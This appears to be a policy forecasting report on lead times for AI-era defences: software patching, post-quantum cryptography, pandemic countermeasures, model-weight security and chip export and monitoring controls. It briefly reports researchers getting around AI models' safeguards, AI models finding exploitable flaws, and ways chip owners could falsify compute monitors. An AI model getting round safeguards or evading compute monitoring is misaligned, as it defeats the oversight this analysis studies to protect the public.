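GLM-5.3's weights became public in August, about four months after Glasswing began. If four months had been enough, the flow of newly found flaws should have been slowing by the autumn, at least in the most important products. Instead, Microsoft fixed 1,411 flaws on 13 October, more than in the whole of 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*, 2026). It had fixed 999 in September and 180 in October 2025 (Cybernews, *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total*, 2026). The US government's database of software flaws added nearly 17,500 in October 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier.

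On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

So far, attacks have risen much less than discoveries. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026), CISA added 245 in 2025 and 283 in 2026 up to the autumn, or about three for every 1,000 flaws reported. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) noted that only 26 of the year's additions by mid-October were in Microsoft products. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic.

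These numbers are evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence that defenders are safe. Signs of an attack often surface months later. Attackers may also have had little need for new flaws while old ones still worked. And because companies were searching much harder than before, the number of discoveries does not show how many flaws remain.

The head start looks too short for the adoption stage. Many companies have to test each update before installing it, in case it breaks something else, and the October batch made that much harder. In a survey by the security company Socura, 22% of British security chiefs said they had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Microsoft's monthly patch day. Hurrying is also risky. The chief executive of Palo Alto Networks partly blamed a recent series of outages on the side effects of patching, according to International Business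 Times Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026).

The slowest users are far behind even these companies. CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with the one Microsoft flaw in the October batch that attackers were already using. In India, by contrast, about 41% of Windows desktop web traffic in September came from Windows 10, which gets security fixes only if the PC's owner signs up for extended support. Microsoft had planned to stop updating Windows 10 in October 2025 but has extended the date twice, to October 2027, because so many people still use it. About one in five Android phones in India runs a version that no longer gets critical system fixes from Google.

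Open models can already attack the kinds of products that people rarely update. Kumari reported that Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find exploitable flaws in wireless drivers and network device software. The four-month head start seems to have been enough for companies like Mozilla to fix most of the flaws they had found by then, but it was too short for many of their users and for the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

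### Replacing cryptography

Two computers with no previous contact use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and check each other's digital signatures. RSA and other common methods rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum algorithms use different mathematics, and the American standards body, NIST, has published standards for them. Most of the remaining work is adoption, which is taking years.

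An organisation first has to find where it uses the old algorithms. Then it has to replace them in an order that keeps everything working, because its employees' computers, the company that issues its certificates and its partners' servers may not all change at once. Algorithms built into chips and firmware, the low-level software that starts a device, are the hardest to replace. The NSA warns that some of these may be impossible to update after purchase, so owners will have to buy new hardware, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

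President Trump's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), set new deadlines for federal agencies to move to post-quantum cryptography. Agencies must change how their most valuable systems establish keys by the end of 2030, and how they sign data by the end of 2031 (Traders Union, *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*). The previous deadline was 2035 (Skadden, 2026). For national security systems, new commercial equipment must support the new algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 agencies must phase out equipment that cannot run them (ExecutiveGov, *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*). Britain asks large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

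Meeting these deadlines may not protect some secrets. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. For example, an adversary could record a message that an agency sends in 2027 and needs to keep secret until 2040. If the adversary learns to break that message's encryption in 2034, it can read the message six years before it stops being sensitive, even if the agency changed its encryption in 2030. To protect long-lived secrets, an agency has to change its encryption before an adversary records the messages.

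AI has made these dates riskier. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No system in use was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), thought this was the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because experts were still choosing the replacements for current ones.

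On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind two standards that NIST had adopted. The company called the attack impractical but said it was now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Outside experts agreed that the attack was far from practical and advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards, since stopping would leave them with RSA. Some also recommended combining several methods and making them easy to replace. An organisation that builds the new algorithms permanently into its hardware might have to switch again.

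Two days later, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the government and were keeping their methods secret. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both had expected to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems, according to DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*.

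That is less than seven months after the announcement, although the companies had known about the weaknesses for some time. They also have the unusual advantage of many good engineers and the power to order their own departments to cooperate. Libnanews' *Encryption* points out that the new date applies only to their own systems. It is a poor guide to how long a water company would need, let alone an entire government. The companies' secrecy gives others some time, but they said themselves that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

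### Pathogens

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that biological threats will be harder to handle at short notice than hacking was. With hacking, a few companies controlled much of the important software, had private access to Mythos, and could patch flaws before attackers found them. They may have needed only a few weeks. Vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take much longer, so a government that first learns of the danger when it tests a new model will have started too late. It would then have to hold the model back for a long time or release it while the public was still vulnerable.

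Their argument about pathogens is convincing, but the one about software looks too optimistic after the October wave. Developers like Mozilla repaired their own code within weeks, but many open-source projects had still not finished after months. Changing cryptography is also largely a software problem, and it takes years. The speed of a defence seems to depend less on whether it is digital or biological than on how many people have to act and whether they must replace physical things.

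The best-known target for biological defence is the 100 Days Mission, which aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat appearing. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine approved in a Western country took roughly three times as long, about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reviews progress each year. In January, its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found that the target was still out of reach in many areas and that investment was falling, according to the Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*.

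CEPI, which funds vaccine development, reports in its *100 Days Mission* that about 25 families of viruses are known to infect people and that most still lack a complete set of approved tests, treatments and vaccines. The US government provided 60% of all funding for such products between 2014 and 2023, so one country's budget decisions can delay the effort. In August 2026, CEPI, RAND Europe and Brown University published a report on how armed forces and health agencies could work together toward the 100-day target, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026).

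Even a vaccine that meets the 100-day target would arrive late for a fast-spreading disease. If infections double every week and nothing slows them, they multiply about 20,000-fold in 100 days, so ten infections become roughly 200,000. Health services would then still have to vaccinate people. Other defences therefore have to hold the disease back during those 100 days, and they work only if they are already in place.

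Leicht and Phillips-Robins mention three countermeasures: screening DNA orders, watching for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. They describe the lead times as long but do not estimate them, and firm figures are hard to find. Each countermeasure is slow for a different reason.

In DNA screening, companies that make DNA to order check both the sequence and the customer. The software exists, so most of the time goes into getting every supplier to use it. An attacker might need only one supplier that doesn't. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that gave federally funded researchers a year before they had to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A year is therefore a reasonable lower limit for a narrow rule, and a worldwide rule would take longer.

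Surveillance needs places to collect samples, laboratories to analyse them and staff who keep working in years without an outbreak. Its lead time depends mainly on how much of a country it has to cover, and a government can shorten it by starting with airports and large cities. Protective equipment is probably the easiest of the three to plan. Good masks already exist and work against unidentified airborne pathogens, so a government can finish buying them before it knows the threat. If it waits for an outbreak, it will compete with other buyers for the same factories' output, as governments did in 2020.

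### Protecting model weights from states

Theft can reduce the diffusion lag to zero, and better security after a theft protects only later models, so the developer has to secure the weights before it trains the dangerous model.

The fullest public study of weight theft, which RAND published in 2024, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. Only the highest level was meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND concluded that reaching it would require much more investment over the following years. Developers can quickly reduce the number of copies of the weights and the number of employees with access to them. Building hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model is running takes longer, as does building data centres that limit how much information can leave them.

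EconoTimes reported that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems and put sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. This does not establish whether a foreign intelligence service could still get in. Far fewer organisations have to adopt these measures than have to install software patches, which makes adoption easier. But the work isn't finished until the slowest organisation has acted, because a spy can target whichever developer or cloud provider has the weakest security. Assuming this will take several years is safer for planning than assuming one.

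### How the lead times compare

The times in the table do not all mean the same thing. Some are measurements, while others are official deadlines that organisations may miss.

| Defence | What the time covers | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patch in US federal agencies | Release of the patch to the deadline | 3 days | Cybernews |
| Patch for a serious open-source flaw | Average in May 2026 | 2 weeks | Anthropic |
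| Moving users off Windows 10 | First planned end of support to the current one | 2 years | Krebs on Security |
| Post-quantum change at OpenAI and Anthropic | Announcement to target | Under 7 months | DT Next |
| Post-quantum change in US federal systems | Order to deadlines | 4.5 years for keys, 5.5 for signatures | Traders Union |
| Post-quantum change in large British organisations | December 2026 to target | About 9 years | Infosecurity Magazine |
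| Vaccines, tests and treatments | Threat appearing to first availability | 100 days (goal, not yet achievable in many areas) | International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat |
| DNA screening for US-funded research | Framework to planned start | 1 year (later reopened) | White House framework, 2024 |
| Surveillance and protective equipment | Decision to readiness | Long, no figure | Leicht and Phillips-Robins |
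| Weights secure against leading states | Start of work to readiness | Years, no date | RAND, 2024 |

The short times at the top mostly cover one stage, or one organisation that can act alone. For most national-security purposes, a forecaster needs the whole lead time. Even if a patch is ready in two weeks, the full defence may take two years if the vulnerable machines are old hospital computers.

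### Which stages AI can shorten

AI has shortened the search for software flaws more than any other stage. It also helps write patches. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for companies, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of reporting flaws to volunteers and waiting. Checking flaws should get faster too, because a model can often prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it in a sandbox. The curl reports suggest that this does not yet work well enough to replace the maintainers' judgement.

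How much AI shortens the total lead time depends on how much of that time is research. In the power-grid example, cutting the six months of design and testing by 90% reduces the total from 30 months to 24.6. To halve the total, AI would also have to speed up manufacturing and installation. It can improve schedules there, but the work still has to wait for equipment and people.

Vaccines are a similar case. In 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so even instant design would have saved very little of the 11 months it took to get the vaccine authorized. AI may help more before an outbreak, by preparing vaccine designs for the many virus families that have none. During an outbreak, a trial has to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond and for any side effects to appear. Regulators could accept less evidence in an emergency, but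 even with better software, they would have to decide whether the added risk was acceptable.

The time that adoption takes varies most. AI agents could list every place where a company uses old cryptography, or test a thousand patches overnight, which might cut adoption from months to days for an organisation with modern systems. Microsoft is testing a way to group patches by the systems they affect, so that administrators can deal with the most urgent ones first. But AI cannot update a phone whose maker has stopped issuing fixes, or pay for a hospital's new scanners. Papadatos, quoted by The Next Web, says that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

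AI also gives the slowest adopters more to do. Work on the year-2000 computer bug, which cost American companies and governments more than $100 billion by one official estimate, ended on a known date, whereas each better AI model can find flaws that the previous one missed. If new models expose another batch of flaws every six months and a hospital needs nine months to install the fixes, the hospital will always be running software with publicly known flaws. Forecasters should not assume that the cyber lead time ever ends for such users, unless those users move to systems that update themselves or take the vulnerable machines off the network.

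## Estimating how long compute controls take to work

A decision to control compute affects a rival's models only after three delays. First, officials have to write the rule and win over other departments, allies and sometimes Congress. Companies then have to change what they sell, rent out or report. Finally, the rival keeps using the chips it already has, so the control affects its models only once it needs more. The control lead time is the sum of these delays, and which one is longest varies a good deal between controls.

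| Control | Writing the rule | Putting it into practice | Until the target's models suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales | Over a year (2022) | Two weeks for most of it | One to two years, longer if the ban leaks |
| Ban on chip-making equipment | Over a year, plus talks with allies | Weeks to months | About five years |
| Limit on renting chips abroad | About three years | Three months | Under a year, by one developer's estimate |
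| Location checks by software | 19 months so far | One to two months | No effect alone |
| Meters built into chips | Not begun | 5.5 to 8 years | Depends on the cap |
| Order to withdraw one hosted model | One day | Same day | Immediate, but only for users |

### Chips and the machines that make them

Researchers who follow export controls expect a ban on chip sales to affect a rival's models after one to two years. A developer that orders chips today needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to receive and install them, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. A ban takes away the chips the developer would have ordered next, so it first affects models that would have come out a year or more later. The upper figures add up to 30 months, so the delay could exceed two years. A ban limits the developer's capacity to run models sooner, because chips can be used for that as soon as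 they are installed.

Equipment controls act further up the supply chain and take longer to work. A factory that cannot buy a new lithography machine keeps using its old ones, so the controls hold it back only when it would otherwise have expanded or moved to finer circuits. The same researchers estimate that chip controls imposed in 2025 would begin to affect Chinese models in 2027, while equipment controls imposed that year would begin to affect them around 2030. Controls on fast memory and chip-design software would probably take longer than chip controls but less time than equipment controls.

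The longest-running equipment control fits this estimate fairly well. China has been unable to buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines since 2019. By about 2023, this was clearly holding back SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which has to print its finest circuits in several passes on older machines. That lowers output and spoils more chips. The effect on chips thus took about four years to become obvious, and models would lag the chips by another year or two. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A shortage of good chips would produce such a gap, though one data centre doesn't show China's total capacity.

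An equipment ban that began in early 2027 would therefore start to affect models around 2032, too late for a hacking capability expected between 2027 and 2029. It could still matter for a danger that arrives in the 2030s.

### The record since 2022

The October 2022 export controls are the obvious test of the one-to-two-year estimate for chips, and at first sight they seem to contradict it. By that estimate, the controls should have begun to hold back Chinese models between October 2023 and October 2024. Yet DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, beat GPT-4.1 at coding and Claude Opus 4 on science questions, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

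This is largely because the 2022 rule missed many of the chips it was meant to stop. It defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could sell China versions with slower connections and about the same computing speed. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced this test with one based on performance density, or computing speed for a given area of chip. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch resellers, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Developers that had already bought the slower-connected chips could keep training with them for years. If we count from the revision, the effect was due between October 2024 and October 2025.

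Shortages appeared in that period, about 21 months after the revision, mainly of compute for running models. Moonshot acknowledged complaints that Kimi K2 was painfully slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Mint also reported that training suffered less because Chinese companies had smuggled in banned chips, improved their methods, and released their models openly so that others could run them.

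The evidence after that is harder to interpret because Washington kept changing the policy. In July 2025 it again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip it had blocked a few months earlier. Around the end of the year it cleared sales of the stronger H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Nobody has yet seen what a ban does when it holds for two years without large gaps. The record supports the estimate for running models, but it suggests that a ban with gaps can take well over two years to visibly harm training.

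Bringing a chip ban into force has been the quickest part of making it work. Most of the 2022 controls took effect within two weeks, although a temporary licence gave some supply chains until April 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). Officials then had to fix flaws in the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

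Some rules never take effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) recounts that the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally withdrew it in November 2026. A government can drop a control with a two-year lead time at any point in those two years, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of that separately.

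### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Renting chips abroad shows how long the rule-writing stage can last. The 2023 revision stopped companies from exporting advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies rented chips there.

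The Bureau issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, 37 months after the 2023 revision. For part of that time, the Bureau seems to have believed it needed a new law, since it supported a bill to give it this power. It now says the 2023 rule always covered renting. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) treats that reading with some amusement. If the Bureau is right, it could have acted three years earlier, and most of the delay was political. If it is wrong, a court might narrow the rule, and the delay could resume.

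The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. It also applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not say, the supplier must assume that a licence is required. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule also covers chips already installed, because their owner needs a licence to start renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold.

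The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. This unit measures computing speed, adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic. Separate sites count together if a network joins them into one pool, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments monthly.

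A developer with 750 H100s could repeat the training run of Kimi K2.5, a good open model from January 2026, in a little over seven months without exceeding the threshold at one site. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Each H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and the calculation assumes 40% of full speed, which is realistic for a large run. In those seven months, the developer could not do the experiments that usually precede such a run as well, or train a much larger successor.

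Companies began to react within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to the Bureau's guidance of 1 December, as reported in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

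The rule could still prove weak in practice. Officials will decide applications case by case, and they have published no criteria. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls the rule a landmark but says the Commerce Department may not enforce it. A week after the rule came out, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over chip diversion and espionage. The rule also does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company that can no longer rent computing power in Malaysia could rent it in Virginia.

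### Moonshot's delay

Moonshot expects losing its overseas computing to affect it much sooner than the one to two years estimated for a sales ban. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would be due around January 2027. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, and that K4 could slip to the middle of 2027. In that case, Moonshot would miss the January date about two months after the rule took effect.

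A rental limit would take effect sooner than a sales ban because rented chips are already in use. It can remove chips halfway through training a model, whereas a sales ban affects chips that a developer would have installed next year. The developer has no chips of its own to use instead, and Moonshot's source said that capacity in China could not fill the gap.

ChinaTalk's figures make the doubling plausible. It estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's compute, but a third of what is suitable for frontier training, because they are in larger clusters. If the time between releases depended only on compute, a developer that lost a third of its supply would take nine months instead of six, and one that lost half would take 12. Moonshot prefers overseas providers, so it could easily be losing half. This is only a consistency check, because nobody outside China knows the totals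 well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put them at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, but gave that figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten.

Other Chinese developers should suffer less. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its hardware. Z.ai is also late with its flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. But one of Reuters' sources blamed this partly on American developers' better defences against distillation, which predate the rule. The rule could push the release into 2027, so any delay will have at least two causes that outsiders cannot easily separate.

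In late November, Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which improves on an existing model with a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on renting compute mainly affect pretraining, which builds a new base model, while defences against distillation affect post-training. Post-training alone had already produced GLM-5.3's gains at building exploits. A compute limit could therefore delay the next flagship model by six months but do little in that time to stop an existing model from getting better at hacking.

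This makes the overall effect hard to predict. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would extend the American lead by six months if enforced. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap might grow from between three and six months to about nine, but attributes part of the increase to the defences against distillation. It seems reasonable to plan for an effect on the most dependent developers within a year, and to assume little or no effect on the others until more of their releases can be compared with the old schedule.

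### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would turn parts of this policy into law. Eastland reported that congressional leaders have agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, and that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December 2026. Both chambers have passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but they still have to pass this one, and the president has to sign it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that in November the White House was giving lawmakers technical comments but had not endorsed the measures.

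The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' access to them in overseas data centres. The administration already blocks Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would mostly prevent it from reversing that policy. If a sales ban takes one to two years to affect models, a ban lasting only the minimum 18 months could expire around the time it began to have an effect.

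The Match Act covers chip-making equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply the controls to foreign companies directly if necessary. Under a late change, companies such as ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned outright from doing so. This change probably makes the Act take longer to work, because machines without maintenance may fail within months or years, while a ban on new machines leaves the old ones running.

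Developing software to track exported AI chips took less time than the debate over whether to require tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies argued that the tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where the chips are.

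Congress also got this far in 2025, but it dropped the Gain AI Act from the defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. A year later, the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips changed the politics. Nobody could have forecast when this would happen, which is a good reason to use a wide range for the time a control takes to gain political support.

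### Monitoring built into hardware

Monitoring can be added to a chip's software, to the circuit board around it or to the chip itself. Engineers estimate that the time required differs by years between the three. A firmware change takes a few weeks at best and realistically one to two months. It can also reach chips already sold, if their owners install it. But an owner with physical control of the chip may be able to remove the software or feed it false information.

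Changing the circuit board takes months. For example, a manufacturer could add a small controller that records a short fingerprint of each set of weights sent to the chip. Training changes the weights constantly, so it produces a huge number of different fingerprints, while running a finished model repeats the same few. An inspector could use this difference to tell training from running a model without seeing the weights. Adding a controller is fairly quick, but a change that needs different memory could take much longer because memory is scarce.

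Changing the chip itself takes more than two years, even when the engineers know what they want. Nvidia expects to release its Feynman chips in 2028, so a design agreed in December 2026 would probably be too late for the first of them. Developers then need time to install the chips and learn to use them. The first models trained on Blackwell appeared about a year after its release, so the first models trained on metered chips would appear around 2030.

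*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives a much longer estimate for tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations: 18 months to 4 years of research and development, then 4 years before enough of the world's chips have them. If work started now, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The hard part is making the meters trustworthy when the chip's owner has a laboratory and a strong incentive to defeat them. The extra circuits would take up little of the chip. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across it, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

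Ansari took the estimate from earlier work published by the think tank CNAS. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay, also relies on CNAS, so it is not an independent check, but it adds figures for chips already in use. Retrofitting them could take 2 to 4 years, and replacing those in major data centres could take 3 to 5. The essay estimates a total of 6 to 12 years for tamper-proof monitoring. A weaker version that only reveals tampering and needs occasional inspections could be ready in 3 to 8 years.

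Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that two states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could within a few years of serious effort. Their summary of what would become verifiable assumes five years. The plan is to install simple monitoring devices next to the chips in data centres, and to build another data centre that both states have checked and that can analyse the results without revealing secrets. Because the devices would sit outside the chips, states would not have to wait for a new generation of chips to replace the old one.

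This explains much of the gap between five years and eight or more. The optimistic plan requires rivals to let in each other's equipment and probably inspectors, while a tamper-proof chip is meant to work where nobody can inspect it. Harack and colleagues otherwise make conservative assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small sites. But their five years count from the start of "serious effort", which has not begun. The UN board's experts disagreed even more widely about verification inside the chip, with estimates ranging from two years to never.

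The time needed also depends on whom the controls target. Cloud companies already record which customers use which chips and for how long. Ansari reports that software using such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. An H100 chip also has counters that track its operations, but a determined owner could falsify their readings. A system based on these records and counters could be working within months. It would probably be good enough for the American government to get honest reports from American laboratories under threat of prosecution, but not to satisfy it about a data centre in China.

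### How much of the stock a new rule covers

A rule that requires monitoring in new chips does not apply to old ones, so its coverage depends on how quickly new chips outnumber them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Suppose that chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and that no chip ever retires. If companies sold 1 million chips in the last year before the rule, they sold 400,000 the year before that, 160,000 the year before that, and so on. All sales before the rule add up to about 1.67 million. In the first year of the rule, companies sell 2.5 million monitored chips, which brings the total to 4.17 million and makes the old chips 40% of it. In the second year they sell another 6.25 million, and the old share falls to 16%.

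In general, the uncovered share after t years is

u(t) = 1/g^t

where g is the yearly growth factor. It falls to 6.4% after three years and 2.6% after four. At a growth factor of only 1.5, the uncovered share would still be 67% after one year and 44% after two, so the result depends heavily on the boom continuing. Recent measurements fit the assumption. The total stock grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 when measured by peak speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

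The newest chips matter more for running models. Epoch AI's measure of how many AI agents the world's chips could serve at once grew 4.6-fold over the same year, mostly because of Blackwell. If that growth continued, chips sold before the rule would provide only 22% of this capacity after one year. Growth will probably slow, since Epoch AI expects a much smaller gain from Nvidia's next generation than from the last.

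The falling percentages can mislead because the number of old chips does not fall. About 20 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025, which implies roughly 50 million at the end of 2026. If a monitoring rule began then, those 50 million would make up 16% of the stock two years later. One in a thousand of them, or 50,000, running at 40% of full speed, could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in less than four days.

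The absolute number of uncovered chips also grows while engineers prepare the rule. If a new chip design takes two years, the uncovered stock when the rule starts is about 310 million H100-equivalents instead of 50 million. A weaker measure that begins at once may therefore leave fewer unmonitored chips than a stronger one that begins in 2029, and a government can do both. Firmware and board changes can also cover some of the old stock.

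The location of chips matters as much as their number. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The United States can directly regulate most of the stock, including old chips, because their owners are subject to American law, but it has much less power over the chips in China.

The same arithmetic helps explain why a sales ban is slow. Suppose China's 10% of the stock stopped growing while the rest grew 2.5-fold a year. China's share would fall to about 4% after one year and 2% after two, though it would still have all its chips. In reality its share would fall more slowly, because Huawei makes chips and smugglers import them. A shrinking share matters in a military contest, where the gap between the two sides is important, but matters less if the danger is one model above a fixed threshold, which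 China's existing chips could train anyway.

### The order of June 2026

The US government has acted much faster than any of this, but against AI models rather than compute. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any foreign user of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. The order worked at once because Anthropic switched off both models. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later, on 30 June, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

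Officials took about 24 hours to decide. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary about it. The government used a 2018 export-control law, so it did not have to write a new rule or consult the public. Rasser, who wants a permanent agency to review such cases, complains that nobody outside knows whether anyone checked Amazon's finding. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

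The order could work this quickly because both models ran on machines that an American company controlled, and switching off a hosted model takes one instruction. The order left Anthropic with all its chips and did not stop it from training a successor on them. It also did not slow Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models did not depend on Fable 5 being available, except perhaps as a source of answers to distil. If either model's weights had been public, no company could have shut off all access to it, even under a government order.

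Compute controls work more slowly than an American letter, but they can limit developers who would ignore one, and they can take effect before a model exists. The government can speed up parts of the process. The November rule lets the Bureau impose a licence requirement on particular shipments by informing the company concerned, so it could stop a delivery of chips to a suspect data centre as quickly as it stopped Fable 5. But the data centre would keep the chips it already had, and the block would still take months or years to affect its customers' models.

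Issuing the June order quickly also left it on weak legal ground. Lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner sending a question to a model on an American server counts as an export, since the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, 11 days after the letter. Anthropic complied within hours, so its response doesn't show how long the order would have taken to work against a company that refused.

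## Estimating how long compute controls stay effective

A compute control can stop working without anyone repealing or breaking it. Suppose a government bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP because building a model with some dangerous capability takes that much. A few years later, developers may be able to build an equally dangerous model with 10^24 FLOP, which the ban allows. How long a control stays effective depends on how fast this requirement falls and how much compute the target can still get.

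### The falling compute requirement

If a fixed capability takes C0 FLOP of training today, and algorithmic progress divides that amount by r every year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C0 / r^t

A target with enough chips for a run of B FLOP reaches the capability when C(t) has fallen to B. That takes

T = log(C0/B) / log(r)

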